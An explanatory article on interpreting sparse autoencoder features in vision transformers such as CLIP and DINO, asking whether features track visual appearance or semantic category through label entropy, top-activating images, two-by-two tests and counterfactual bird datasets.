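# Whether sparse autoencoder features in vision models track visual appearance or semantic category

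## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and what the question asks

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few parts from a dictionary of thousands. Each entry in the dictionary is called a feature, and many respond to a recognisable kind of input. Researchers first developed the technique on language models, and since about 2024 they have applied it to vision models, which classify, search and describe images. To name a feature, researchers typically look at the images it responds to most strongly and identify what they share.

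A feature's name can be ambiguous. Suppose a feature in a vision model responds most strongly to food photographs with tomatoes in them. It may respond to a look that tomatoes happen to have (red, glossy, round), or to tomatoes as a kind of thing, whatever they look like. It may respond only when both are present. Or it may respond to the dishes in which tomatoes usually appear. Real features raise the same question, and the answer depends partly on how the model and the autoencoder work.

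### From an image to a set of vectors

Most of the models in this literature are vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design, which treats an image much as a language model treats a sentence. The model cuts the image into a grid of square patches, flattens each patch's pixel values into a list, and multiplies that list by a learned matrix to get a vector. It then adds another learned vector that marks the patch's place in the grid. One extra vector, the CLS token (short for "class"), goes at the front of the sequence. It doesn't correspond to any part of the image, and its final state serves as the model's representation of the whole image.

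The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the "Base" size. In each layer, a step called self-attention lets every vector take in information from all the others, and a small network then processes each vector separately. Since attention spans the whole image from the first layer, a patch vector deep in the model may describe more than the pixels in its patch. The vector for a slice of tomato may also carry information about the plate, the basil and the fork. So a feature that activates exactly on the tomato patches could still be responding to what surrounds the tomato. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes features that have no clear location in the image.

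These vectors get their form from the architecture and their content from training. Studies of vision features repeatedly use two training methods.

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One network turns each image into a vector, and another does the same for each text. In each batch, training raises the similarity between the vectors of matching images and texts and lowers it for all mismatched pairs.

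In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained DINO without text or labels. A student network receives one cropped or distorted view of an image and learns to match a teacher network's output for another view of the same image. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's.

DINO's training randomly changes the colours of images, and rewards similar outputs for a picture of a tomato and a recoloured copy of it. CLIP's training distorts images only by cropping them at random, and colour information helps the network match an image to a caption that mentions "red". Colour may therefore matter more to CLIP's features than to DINO's, though the training method alone isn't enough to tell whether it matters to any particular feature.

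### Why researchers do not simply read the neurons

Many of a model's neurons, the individual numbers that a layer computes, are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. These neurons are polysemantic, while a monosemantic unit responds to only one concept. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts.

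A neuron that responds to both cats and cars might represent a single visual concept, such as sleekness. If so, it should also respond to snakes and ferrets. According to *what are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, researchers who ran experiments of this kind found that the neuron responded only to cats and cars.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered the best-known explanation. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. A network that gives each property of its input a direction can therefore store more properties than it has neurons, which is called superposition. This causes interference, since reading off one property picks up a little of the others. Interference stays low when properties are rare,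 because two rare properties seldom occur together. In one of the paper's small networks, which had only two dimensions, the directions for five properties formed a pentagon when each property was absent 90% of the time. When the properties were common, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest.

Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, but they can also occur without it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that perpendicular feature directions also produce polysemantic neurons when they are not aligned with the neurons' axes, and that such neurons arise in networks with spare capacity. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

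A unit can be monosemantic without detecting a semantic category. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), the instructions to the AI model that judged neurons allowed "glossy surfaces" or "striped patterns" as a single concept, even where the objects differed. By that standard, a neuron for gloss is as monosemantic as a neuron for tomatoes. Whether a unit counts as monosemantic also depends on which concepts one treats as basic. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) compares two small networks that sort points into the four quadrants of a plane, one with monosemantic neurons and one with polysemantic neurons. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the first network's neurons count as polysemantic and the second's as monosemantic.

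### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions that need not line up with neurons. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use the standard form. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be one patch vector with $d$ entries, and let the dictionary have $n$ features, with $n$ much larger than $d$. Then

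$$\mathbf{h} = W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$$

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{h})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The first two lines are the encoder. The $n \times d$ matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per feature, and each row is a template that the patch vector is compared with. The vector $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$, with $d$ entries, shifts the origin from which the patch vector is measured, and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$, with $n$ entries, sets each feature's threshold. The result $\mathbf{h}$ holds $n$ raw scores. ReLU sets negative scores to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, giving the $n$ activations in $f(\mathbf{x})$.

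The third line is the decoder, where $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a $d \times n$ matrix whose column $i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$. The reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the sum of the decoder directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$.

Training adjusts both matrices and both offset vectors to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

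The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all activations (the L1 norm). The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight.

Suppose the other features leave an error vector with component $c$ along some feature's unit-length decoder direction. Giving that feature an activation $a$ changes the loss by $a^2 - 2ac + \lambda a$, which is smallest at $a = c - \lambda/2$. The penalty therefore keeps the feature off unless $c$ exceeds $\lambda/2$, and shrinks its activation by $\lambda/2$ when it is on.

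This shrinkage is one reason for the main alternative, the top-k rule. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the encoder keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the others to zero. The loss is just the reconstruction error, and $k$ directly sets the maximum number of active features. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) uses the rule on vision models, applying a ReLU first and keeping every decoder direction at length one.

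For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) uses a CLIP model that divides an image into 14 × 14 patches. Together with the CLS token, these give 197 vectors of 768 entries each. The autoencoder takes these vectors as input after the eleventh of the model's twelve layers and has 49,152 features, 64 for each vector entry.

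Now picture a photograph of a salad and a patch that lies on tomato skin. All activations and scores from here on are invented.

1. The patch leaves the eleventh layer as a vector $\mathbf{x}$ of 768 numbers, and the autoencoder subtracts $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$.
2. The tomato feature's encoder row matches the result with a score of 4.1. Its threshold takes off 0.9, which leaves an activation of 3.2.
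3. A cucumber feature scores 0.5, its threshold also takes off 0.9, and ReLU turns the resulting −0.4 into zero. All but 30 of the 49,152 features end at zero in this way.
4. The decoder adds 3.2 times the tomato feature's direction, 1.4 times the direction of a feature for bright highlights, and the contributions of the other 28, and then adds $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$.
5. If the rebuilt vector misses the original by a squared distance of 0.60, the activations sum to 25 and $\lambda$ is 0.01, the loss is 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85.

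With a top-k rule and $k = 20$, the ten weakest of the 30 active features would drop out as well.

The sparse autoencoder never uses the word "tomato". A person picks that name for a feature later, after looking at images. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) stress that a large dictionary, nearly perpendicular directions and few active features, even together, do not guarantee concepts that people would recognise.

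The sparsity penalty can be lower when one feature mixes two concepts. Suppose the model has perpendicular directions of length one for "tomato" and "red", and a patch contains one unit of each. Two separate features rebuild the patch with an L1 penalty of 2. A single feature halfway between them rebuilds it equally well with an activation, and so a penalty, of √2 (about 1.41). Under top-k, the mixed feature takes one slot instead of two. This advantage disappears once the training images contain enough red things that aren't tomatoes, or tomatoes that aren't red, because the mixed feature rebuilds those badly. A dictionary trained only on food photographs is therefore more likely to contain a merged "red tomato" feature than one trained on a broad collection with many red cars and balls.

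### Four hypotheses about the tomato feature

There are four main possibilities for what the tomato feature responds to.

- **Appearance:** it responds to red, glossy, round things, whatever they are.
- **Category:** it responds to tomatoes across the different ways they can look.
- **Conjunction:** it responds only when a tomato is present and is also red, glossy and round.
- **Context:** it responds to surroundings that usually accompany tomatoes, such as a plate, melted cheese or a prepared dish.

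Five images distinguish features that track visual appearance from features that track semantic category. In the table, the pizza is a white one with nothing red on it, and the ball and the drawing are on a plain background.

| Hypothesis | Ripe tomato | Green tomato | Line drawing of a tomato | Red ball | Pizza with no tomato |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Strong | Weak | Weak or none | Strong | None |
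| Category | Strong | Strong | Strong | None | None |
| Conjunction | Strong | None | None | None | None |
| Context | Strong in a dish, none on a plain background | Strong in a dish, none on a plain background | None | None | Strong |

The green tomato and the red ball are the most useful images for distinguishing appearance from category, because each has only one of the two properties. The two-by-two test covers all four combinations of these properties. The conjunction hypothesis is harder to test because it mostly predicts that the feature will stay inactive, which can happen for other reasons. For example, a category feature will also stay inactive if the model does not recognise the drawing as a tomato.

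Real activations also vary in strength. A feature might activate at 3.2 for a ripe tomato, 1.5 for a green one and 0.8 for a red ball, in which case it tracks mostly category and partly appearance. A feature that responds fully to both the green tomato and the red ball, but to little else, fits none of the four rows. It would be polysemantic, with tomatoes as one concept and red balls as another.

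All four hypotheses concern what makes the feature respond. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which raising or suppressing a feature should also change the model's behaviour in ways that fit the concept. A feature could meet every prediction in the category row and still not affect what the model does with tomatoes.

### Why ordinary photographs leave the hypotheses tied

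Things in the same category tend to look alike and turn up in the same places. Most photographed tomatoes are red and glossy, and most are on or near food. An ordinary photograph of a tomato therefore fits all four hypotheses.

Suppose that 95% of the tomatoes in a collection of photographs are red, glossy and round, that 95% of the red, glossy, round things in it are tomatoes, and that nine images that activate the feature all show ripe tomatoes. If the feature responds equally to all tomatoes, the chance that all nine are ripe is 0.95⁹, or about 0.63. If it responds equally to everything red, glossy and round, the chance that all nine are tomatoes is also 0.63. The images therefore can't separate category from appearance. They favour the conjunction hypothesis, under which the feature requires both and nine ripe tomatoes are certain, but only by a factor of 1.6. One green tomato or red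 ball among the nine would be stronger evidence than the other eight images together, but ordinary collections contain few of either.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, found the same difficulty in real features. Two features in one dictionary could respond to the same regions of nearly identical images, even though one encoded whether a pattern was present and the other how dense it was. They argue that the problem is worse in collections of closely related categories, such as bird species. Labels do not settle what a feature encodes either, because label entropy, which measures how widely a feature's response spreads over the labelled categories, is also low for a feature that responds to a look only one category has.

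### Two senses of "category"

Even if the tomato feature passes every test in the category row, saying that the model has the category can mean two things. It can mean that the model responds similarly to varied instances, such as ripe, green, sliced and drawn tomatoes, or that it connects those instances to the word "tomato".

A vision model can group images by category without connecting them to words, as DINO does. Caron and colleagues stored DINO's vectors for labelled ImageNet images, then gave each new image the label that won a vote among its nearest neighbours. The best small version of DINO was right 78.3% of the time. The network had learned from images alone, and labels were used only in the vote. This result does not establish how far the grouping goes beyond visual similarity, because photographs in an ImageNet category often look alike.

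CLIP's connection to words is between its final image vector and its final text vector, so a feature from the eleventh layer does not automatically share it. The connection could also depend on appearance. If the word "tomato" appears in captions mostly when the image shows something red and round, a feature for red, round things will help match the image to the word. Lim and colleagues found a CLIP feature that responds to the word MILK in an image. To count as linking the category to its name, such a feature would also have to respond to milk in images without lettering. Otherwise, it may be an appearance feature for a certain set of letters.

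The term "category feature" requires only the first sense. A DINO feature can therefore qualify without any link to language. Calling it "tomato" describes the images it groups, using a word that was not part of the model's training.

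## What the most strongly activating images and their labels show

Naming a feature from the images that activate it most strongly takes only a trained autoencoder and a collection of images.

1. Run every image through the vision model and the autoencoder's encoder, and record the feature's activation on each patch.
2. Combine the patch activations into one score per image, such as their average.
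3. Sort the images by score and keep the top ten or so.
4. Display each of these top-activating images with its activation map, which leaves the patches where the feature is active bright and darkens the rest.
5. Look for something that the bright areas share, and name the feature after it.

The choice of score in step 2 can change the name a person gives the feature. Suppose a pizza covered in tomato sauce has 100 patches with an activation of 0.5, while a salad has one cherry tomato covering 4 patches with an activation of 6.0 (invented figures). Averaged over 196 patches, the pizza ranks higher, with 0.26 to the salad's 0.12. If the score is the highest activation on any patch, the salad ranks higher, with 6.0 to 0.5. Averaging, which Lim and colleagues use for this step, favours things that fill the frame. A person who saw only the images with the highest averages might call this feature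 "pizza".

Step 5 can be automated. In the version by Chiaburu and colleagues, a captioning model describes each cell of a 4 × 4 grid laid over the image. A language model receives the captions and activations for five of a feature's top ten images and names the concept they seem to share. It then uses that concept to predict the activations for the other five top images and for five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, where 1 is a perfect match. Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset. Poor captions and poor predictions also lower the score, so these results don't show how much the features themselves contribute to the low scores.

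Even a perfect score would not show whether a feature tracks tomatoes or just their appearance. If the top images all show ripe tomatoes and the random images show dogs and bridges, "tomato" and "something red and glossy" predict the same activations. The captions may also bias the answer towards appearance, because the captioning model is instructed to describe textures, shapes and colours.

### PatchSAE on ImageNet and Food-101

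Lim and colleagues trained their CLIP autoencoder, PatchSAE, on ImageNet photographs. Many features that activated rarely and weakly had top images with nothing recognisable in common. Features that activated often and strongly were easier to interpret.

One case study compared two images labelled "hen" that differed in style or background. A feature named "hen" was active in both images, on the patches showing the bird. Features for yellow and for netting were each active in only one image. The hen feature evidently doesn't need one particular background, which counts against some versions of the context hypothesis. But both images show a bird with a hen's shape and feathers, so the feature could be responding to the category or to the bird's appearance.

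The label "yellow" describes appearance, but a feature with that label may track a semantic category. Top images showing yellow buses, lemons and raincoats would support the label. If they all showed yellow flowers, the feature might instead respond to flowers of any color, or only to yellow flowers.

Printed words provide a sharper test, because a word doesn't look like the thing it names. Besides the feature for the printed word MILK, Lim and colleagues found features that respond both to a word and to pictures of what it means, including features for cake, tooth and Christmas. Responses to both cupcakes and the word "cake" are better evidence for a category feature than responses to any number of similar cupcakes, provided that some of the images show the word alone. If the word appears only on a bakery sign above a tray of cakes, the feature could be responding just to the cakes.

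The ImageNet-trained features were then applied to other collections, including Food-101, which has 1,000 photographs of each of 101 dishes, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Food-101*. A Christmas feature still picked out images with Christmas objects or styles. The top Food-101 images for a feature associated with hockey and skating included one with a hockey game in the background and one with a game character on roller skates. On collections of flowers and pets, the same feature's average activation was low, and its top images had no clear connection to hockey.

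Every photograph in Food-101 has a dish label, including the one that shows a hockey game, so naming the hockey feature from those labels would give it a food name.

The strength of the activations matters as well as their order, because every collection has top-ranked images, even one that lacks what the feature responds to most strongly. Suppose the tomato feature's top images in Food-101 are all ripe tomatoes with activations around 0.4, while red cars in ImageNet reach 5.0 (these numbers are also invented). The feature then probably responds to glossy red surfaces, and tomatoes are just the closest match among photographs of food.

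### Label entropy on a collection of dishes

Lim and colleagues calculate label entropy, the spread of a feature's response over labels, from its top images, following an earlier study of CLIP features. Let $s_c$ be the feature's total activation over the top images with label $c$. Then

$$p_c = \frac{s_c}{\sum_{c'} s_{c'}}, \qquad H = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of the total activation that goes to label $c$, and $H$ is the entropy. If all the top images have the same label, that label's share is 1 and the entropy is 0. If the activation is spread evenly over $n$ labels, the entropy is $\ln n$.

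Food-101 has labels for pizza, bruschetta, caprese salad and Greek salad, but none for tomato. A tomato feature that responds equally to these four dishes gives each a share of ¼, so its entropy is

$$H = -4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \ln \tfrac{1}{4} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

A feature for the look of a single dish, such as the browned cheese on French onion soup, has an entropy of 0. The tomato feature in this example responds to exactly one ingredient and misses none of the dishes, but its entropy is higher, only because the labels name dishes. Using low entropy as the sign of a specific feature would therefore make the cheese feature look better than the tomato feature.

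Researchers use low entropy as a sign that a feature or neuron is meaningful. Lim and colleagues found that interpretable features with lower entropy tended to represent distinct content, such as a specific class, while those with higher entropy tended to represent a shared style. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) applies a related measure to the neurons of a CLIP model. It calculates entropy over the properties in each neuron's top images and prioritizes the neurons with the lowest values as more likely to be semantically meaningful.

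On Food-101, however, features of every kind can have low or high entropy, as these hypothetical examples show.

| What the feature responds to | Example with low entropy | Example with high entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A look | Shiny green pods, mostly in edamame | Red gloss, in pizza, bruschetta and salads |
| A category | Edamame | Tomato |
| A context | Plates with hollows for snails, under escargots | White plates, under most dishes |

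Low entropy is consistent with a feature that tracks the look of shiny pods and with one that tracks edamame itself. High entropy doesn't distinguish appearance from category either, because both a colour and an ingredient can appear in many dishes. Changing the labels doesn't help, because relabelling the photographs by whether they contain tomato would reduce the entropy to 0 for both the tomato feature and a red-gloss feature with the same top images.

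The number of top images also limits the entropy. With ten equally strong images, it can't exceed ln 10, or about 2.30, even though Food-101 has 101 labels. A small difference in strength can also leave most of a feature's labels out of the top images. If the tomato feature responds slightly more strongly to tomatoes on pizza, all ten top images may be pizzas. Its entropy is then 0, although it also responds to the other three dishes.

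According to the Food-101 card, some training images have wrong labels and some have intense colours. Wrong labels tend to raise the label entropy of a feature that responds to one dish. Intense colours push the reddest photographs up the ranking of any feature that is partly sensitive to red, so its top images may make red seem more important to the feature than it is.

Lim and colleagues pair entropy with the label standard deviation, which measures how spread out the label numbers of the top images are. ImageNet's label numbers follow WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning, so related labels tend to have nearby numbers. A dog feature whose top images cover many breeds may have high entropy but a low standard deviation, because the breeds' numbers are close together. A feature for blue should have high values of both.

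The entropy and standard deviation of a feature's image labels can distinguish a colour found on unrelated objects from a broad category. They are less useful for visual traits that related things share, because a feature for fur could have the same high entropy and low standard deviation as a feature for dogs.

On Food-101, the label standard deviation doesn't show how closely related a feature's categories are, because the labels are numbered alphabetically. Bruschetta is 10, caprese salad 13, Greek salad 48 and pizza 76, which gives the tomato feature a standard deviation of about 27. A feature that responded equally to caprese salad and carrot cake, numbers 13 and 14, would have a standard deviation of 0.5. Scores that don't use labels, such as the MonoSemanticity score, avoid this problem by comparing a feature's activating images with one another.

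### Two bird features

Annotations of visible properties can be more informative than class labels. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) used annotated photographs of 200 bird species to study an autoencoder with 3,072 features. They looked for annotated properties that recurred among each feature's top images. The autoencoder was trained on CLIP's CLS token, so each feature has one activation per photograph, which doesn't show where in the picture the feature is active.

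The images that most strongly activated feature 511 showed several kinds of gull, all grey above and white below. Chatzoudis and colleagues counted how often the feature was active in each species, using about 30 photographs for most of them. Some of these species are gulls without this colouring, and others have the colouring but are not gulls. The last two columns of the table describe typical adult birds and come from general knowledge of the species.

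| Species | Photographs in which feature 511 is active | Grey above and white below? | Gull? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western gull | 97% | Yes | Yes |
| Heermann's gull | 93% | No, grey below | Yes |
| Ivory gull | 77% | No, white all over | Yes |
| Least tern | 77% | Yes | No |
| Mallard | 77% | No | No |

The feature responds to Heermann's gulls and ivory gulls, which lack the grey-and-white pattern, and this counts against the pattern as the whole explanation. It also responds to least terns, which aren't gulls, and this counts against the label "gull". Mallards are ducks and fit neither label. The label "gulls with the grey-and-white pattern" also fails, because it predicts no response to any of these four species.

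Context is a serious alternative explanation, since all five species live on or near water and the feature was almost never active for warblers, buntings or hummingbirds, which mostly don't. But water can't be the whole explanation, because the feature was active in only 10% of photographs of red-breasted mergansers, which are also ducks, and 17% of those of brown pelicans. The rate for white pelicans was 40%, so plumage colour may matter, though with so few photographs the difference could be partly chance.

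Feature 511 most plausibly responds to a mixture of properties common among gulls, perhaps including a watery background. The percentages don't show how much each property contributes, because a weak activation counts the same as a strong one. Mallards, for example, might activate the feature often but weakly. Frequency and strength do differ in these data. Slaty-backed gulls appear among the images that activate the feature most strongly, but they are not among the ten species that activate it most often.

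Label entropy would miss most of this. The collection has eight species of gull, so a perfect gull feature that responded equally to all of them would have an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.08, and would look less specific than a feature for the plumage of one species.

The images that most strongly activated feature 3067 showed birds with white throats and black eyes. Chatzoudis and colleagues interpret the feature as representing a visual property shared across species, unlike the gull feature. It was active in 60% of photographs of ringed kingfishers, 40% of white-breasted kingfishers, 30% of belted kingfishers, 23% of scissor-tailed flycatchers and 17% of green kingfishers. For Laysan albatrosses, pelagic cormorants, frigatebirds and boat-tailed grackles, the rates were 10% to 13%.

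Four of the five species with the highest rates are kingfishers, so a category feature for kingfishers that sometimes responds to other birds fits these numbers about as well as a feature for white throats does. A feature for long bills might also explain them, since kingfishers, albatrosses, cormorants and frigatebirds all have long bills, although flycatchers and grackles fit this less well. The pied kingfisher is a problem for both the kingfisher and white-throat explanations, because it belongs to the kingfisher family and has a white throat and dark eyes but isn't among the listed species.

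The top images are also stronger evidence for one property in the feature's description than for the other. Most birds have dark eyes, so top images will often share them by chance. If 90% of the photographs showed birds with black eyes (an invented figure), ten random ones would all show them about 35% of the time. If 30% showed white throats, ten random photographs would all show them about six times in a million. A shared white throat is therefore much stronger evidence of a link to the feature, though the feature may be responding to something else about the same birds. Chatzoudis and colleagues say they mainly want to use the features to improve classification, not to claim that people can interpret them.

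### What a ranking can rule out

The images that most strongly activate a feature show which inputs go with it, and one unexpected image can be enough to rule out a proposed label. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), an image generated to activate one neuron in GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes. A more varied set of generated images, some without eyes, suggested that the neuron responded mostly to fur texture. The photographs that activated it included a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur, which is consistent with a feature for that texture but not with one for the category of dogs.

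The same article describes a neuron that responds to several kinds of ball with different surfaces and colours. The neuron is therefore not responding to one particular surface or colour, but it could be responding to roundness, which all the balls share. An orange or a globe among the top images would point to roundness, while a rugby ball would point to the category.

A feature's top images might all show ripe tomatoes, which would not reveal whether it tracks appearance or category. Images that separate the two, such as green tomatoes and red balls, may lie further down the ranking. *Feature Visualization* points out that photographs from a dataset can be examined across the whole range of a neuron's activations. A researcher could take twenty images from the top, twenty from the middle and twenty with activations just above zero. If green tomatoes appear in the middle and red balls near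 the bottom, the feature tracks category more than appearance.

Sampling more widely still shows only an association between images and activations. According to *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, the patch where a feature activates may not be what causes the activation. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that a coherent set of top images may not establish that a feature influences what the model does.

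The image collection also limits which names for a feature a researcher can rule out from a ranking. If Food-101 contains no green tomatoes and no red balls, the researcher has to find or make those images and run them through the model to test whether a feature responds to tomatoes or to red, round objects.

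## Testing a feature with look-alikes, drawings and recoloured objects

The two-by-two test uses images of ripe tomatoes, green tomatoes, red balls and grey balls. A researcher collects a few dozen images of each type on similar plain backgrounds and averages the feature's activation for each type.

### The arithmetic of the two-by-two test

Let $T_1$ and $T_0$ be the mean activations for ripe and green tomatoes, and $B_1$ and $B_0$ those for red and grey balls. Then

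$$\text{effect of look} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(T_1 - T_0) + (B_1 - B_0)\right]$$

$$\text{effect of category} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(T_1 - B_1) + (T_0 - B_0)\right]$$

$$\text{interaction} = (T_1 - T_0) - (B_1 - B_0)$$

The effect of look is the average rise in activation when the object turns red but its category stays the same. The effect of category is the average rise when a tomato replaces a ball. The interaction is how much more activation rises when a tomato turns red than when a ball does. The table gives all three values for three features, using invented activations.

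| Type of feature | Ripe tomato | Green tomato | Red ball | Grey ball | Effect of look | Effect of category | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 8.0 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Category | 8.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 6.75 | 0.5 |
| Conjunction | 8.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 6.5 |

Making the object red raises the appearance feature's activation by 6.0, whether the object is a tomato or a ball. That activation is only 1.5 higher for a tomato than for a ball of the same colour. The category feature's activation is higher for a tomato than for a ball, by 7.0 when both are red and by 6.5 when neither is. Making a tomato red raises the conjunction feature's activation by 7.0, but making a ball red raises it by only 0.5.

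It helps to check the interaction before the two averages, because features that respond differently can have the same averages. A feature with activations of 8.0, 4.25, 4.25 and 0.5 would match the conjunction feature's effects of 3.75 for both look and category, but it would have no interaction. It responds fairly well to anything red and to any tomato, whereas the conjunction feature barely responds to either property alone.

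Green tomatoes and red balls are enough to show which effect is larger, because $T_0 - B_1$ always equals the effect of category minus the effect of look. For the appearance feature, $T_0 - B_1$ is 2.0 − 6.5 = −4.5, and the difference between the two effects is 1.5 − 6.0 = −4.5. Measuring the interaction requires all four kinds of object.

An interaction can arise from the feature's threshold alone. Suppose a feature's encoder gives 4 points for a tomato and 4 for red, and the threshold subtracts 5. A ripe tomato then scores 3. Green tomatoes and red balls score −1 and grey balls −5, and ReLU sets all of these to zero. The activations have an interaction of 3, but the raw scores have none. This is still a conjunction feature, but the raw scores for green tomatoes and red balls are only 1 point below zero, so a slightly orange tomato might activate the feature.

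Detecting a small interaction also requires many images. If activations within each kind of image have a standard deviation of 2.0 and there are 25 images of each kind, the standard error is 0.4 for each of the two effects and 0.8 for the interaction. The category feature's interaction of 0.5 would then be indistinguishable from zero.

*SALVE* (2025) describes a feature from the image classifier ResNet-18 that is strongly associated with the class "golf ball" and would be a good candidate for this test. An image generated to activate it showed objects with a golf ball's dimpled texture, so it could be responding to golf balls or to dimples. A researcher could compare its activation on close-up golf balls, golf balls too far away for the dimples to show, dimpled lampshades and smooth lampshades. In one photograph, a different feature was active on the ball's surface texture, which is some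 reason to think the "golf ball" feature tracks more than texture, but both could be texture features that overlap.

### Classifiers tested on sketches and artworks

Drawings and paintings of an object keep its category but change many aspects of its appearance at once. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) used them to test whole dictionaries in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. They trained autoencoders on the vectors that DINOv2 (a successor to DINO), CLIP and a ResNet classifier produce for whole ImageNet photographs. They then trained a linear classifier on the feature activations. For each label, this classifier multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, then picks the label with the highest total. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on each model's original vectors.

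The classifiers learned only from ordinary ImageNet photographs. The table gives their accuracy, in percent, on ImageNet's validation photographs and on four other collections.

| Test images | DINOv2 vectors | DINOv2 features | CLIP vectors | CLIP features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 83.23 | 83.84 | 79.67 | 81.85 |
| New photographs | 75.00 | 75.46 | 70.16 | 72.54 |
| Pencil sketches | 62.18 | 63.38 | 53.50 | 53.83 |
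| Photographs selected to be hard | 58.19 | 61.83 | 42.07 | 39.56 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 75.15 | 66.31 | 57.54 | 55.77 |

Olson and colleagues conclude that autoencoder features generalise better than the original vectors. Their figures support this for new photographs and sketches with both DINOv2 and CLIP. But DINOv2's features lost 8.8 points on artistic renditions, and CLIP's features did worse on both artistic renditions and hard photographs. ResNet's features did worse on all five collections.

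A classifier can succeed on sketches even if no single feature responds specifically to a category across different looks. Suppose it scores "tomato" by adding the activations of three appearance features: red gloss, a round outline and a leafy stalk. In a photograph, these are 4, 3 and 2, for a total of 9. In a pencil sketch, the gloss disappears and the total drops to 5. If the classifier scores "ball" on the round outline alone, "ball" gets 3 for the sketch, so the classifier still picks "tomato". The outline feature responds equally to the photograph and the sketch, but it also responds to balls, so it doesn't track the category "tomato".

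A classifier's failure on artworks is equally ambiguous. The dictionary might contain a feature that responds to tomatoes in every style, but a classifier trained on photographs could rely on a feature for red gloss instead, because that feature identifies tomatoes in photographs about as well. So the drop from 75.15% to 66.31% doesn't show that DINOv2's dictionary lacks category features.

Testing a feature on drawings requires the same two-by-two design, with style in place of colour. If a feature's activation averages 8.0 for photographs of tomatoes, 6.0 for sketches of tomatoes, and 0.5 for both photographs and sketches of balls (invented figures), the feature tracks the category despite a large change in appearance.

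### Birds with one attribute replaced

Image generators can produce some combinations of species and attributes that don't exist in nature. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset of 38,400 generated bird images, each showing a bird with one attribute that its species lacks, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. It covers 33 species and 32 substituted attributes, including colours, patterns and beak shapes, in 768 combinations with 50 images each.

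Prompting the image generator for a blue jay with a yellow crown tended to produce an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two images in parallel, one of the blue jay and one of a bird that more naturally has a yellow crown. Early in the process, they averaged the two wherever the generator's predictions for them were similar, and gradually let the images diverge. They made 500 images for each combination, used a question-answering model to check for the new attribute, and kept the 50 it was most confident about. Human reviewers then removed unreliable attributes and combinations.

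The dataset was designed for concept bottleneck models, which first predict an image's attributes and then use them to choose a label. The best of these models detected 45.7% of the substituted attributes, while people identified 94.0%. Some of the models had scored above 95% on the same attributes in ordinary bird photographs. CLIP had a similar problem. When its larger version had to choose among the possible values of an attribute, it picked the new value 45.5% of the time and the original value 26.8% of the time. Random guessing would pick each about 9% of the time.

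These errors are the reverse of the tomato problem. A unit named "blue crown" that stays active for a blue jay with a yellow crown is named after a visual trait but may track the species. However, the results concern the models' final answers, so they don't show whether any particular feature inside CLIP behaves this way.

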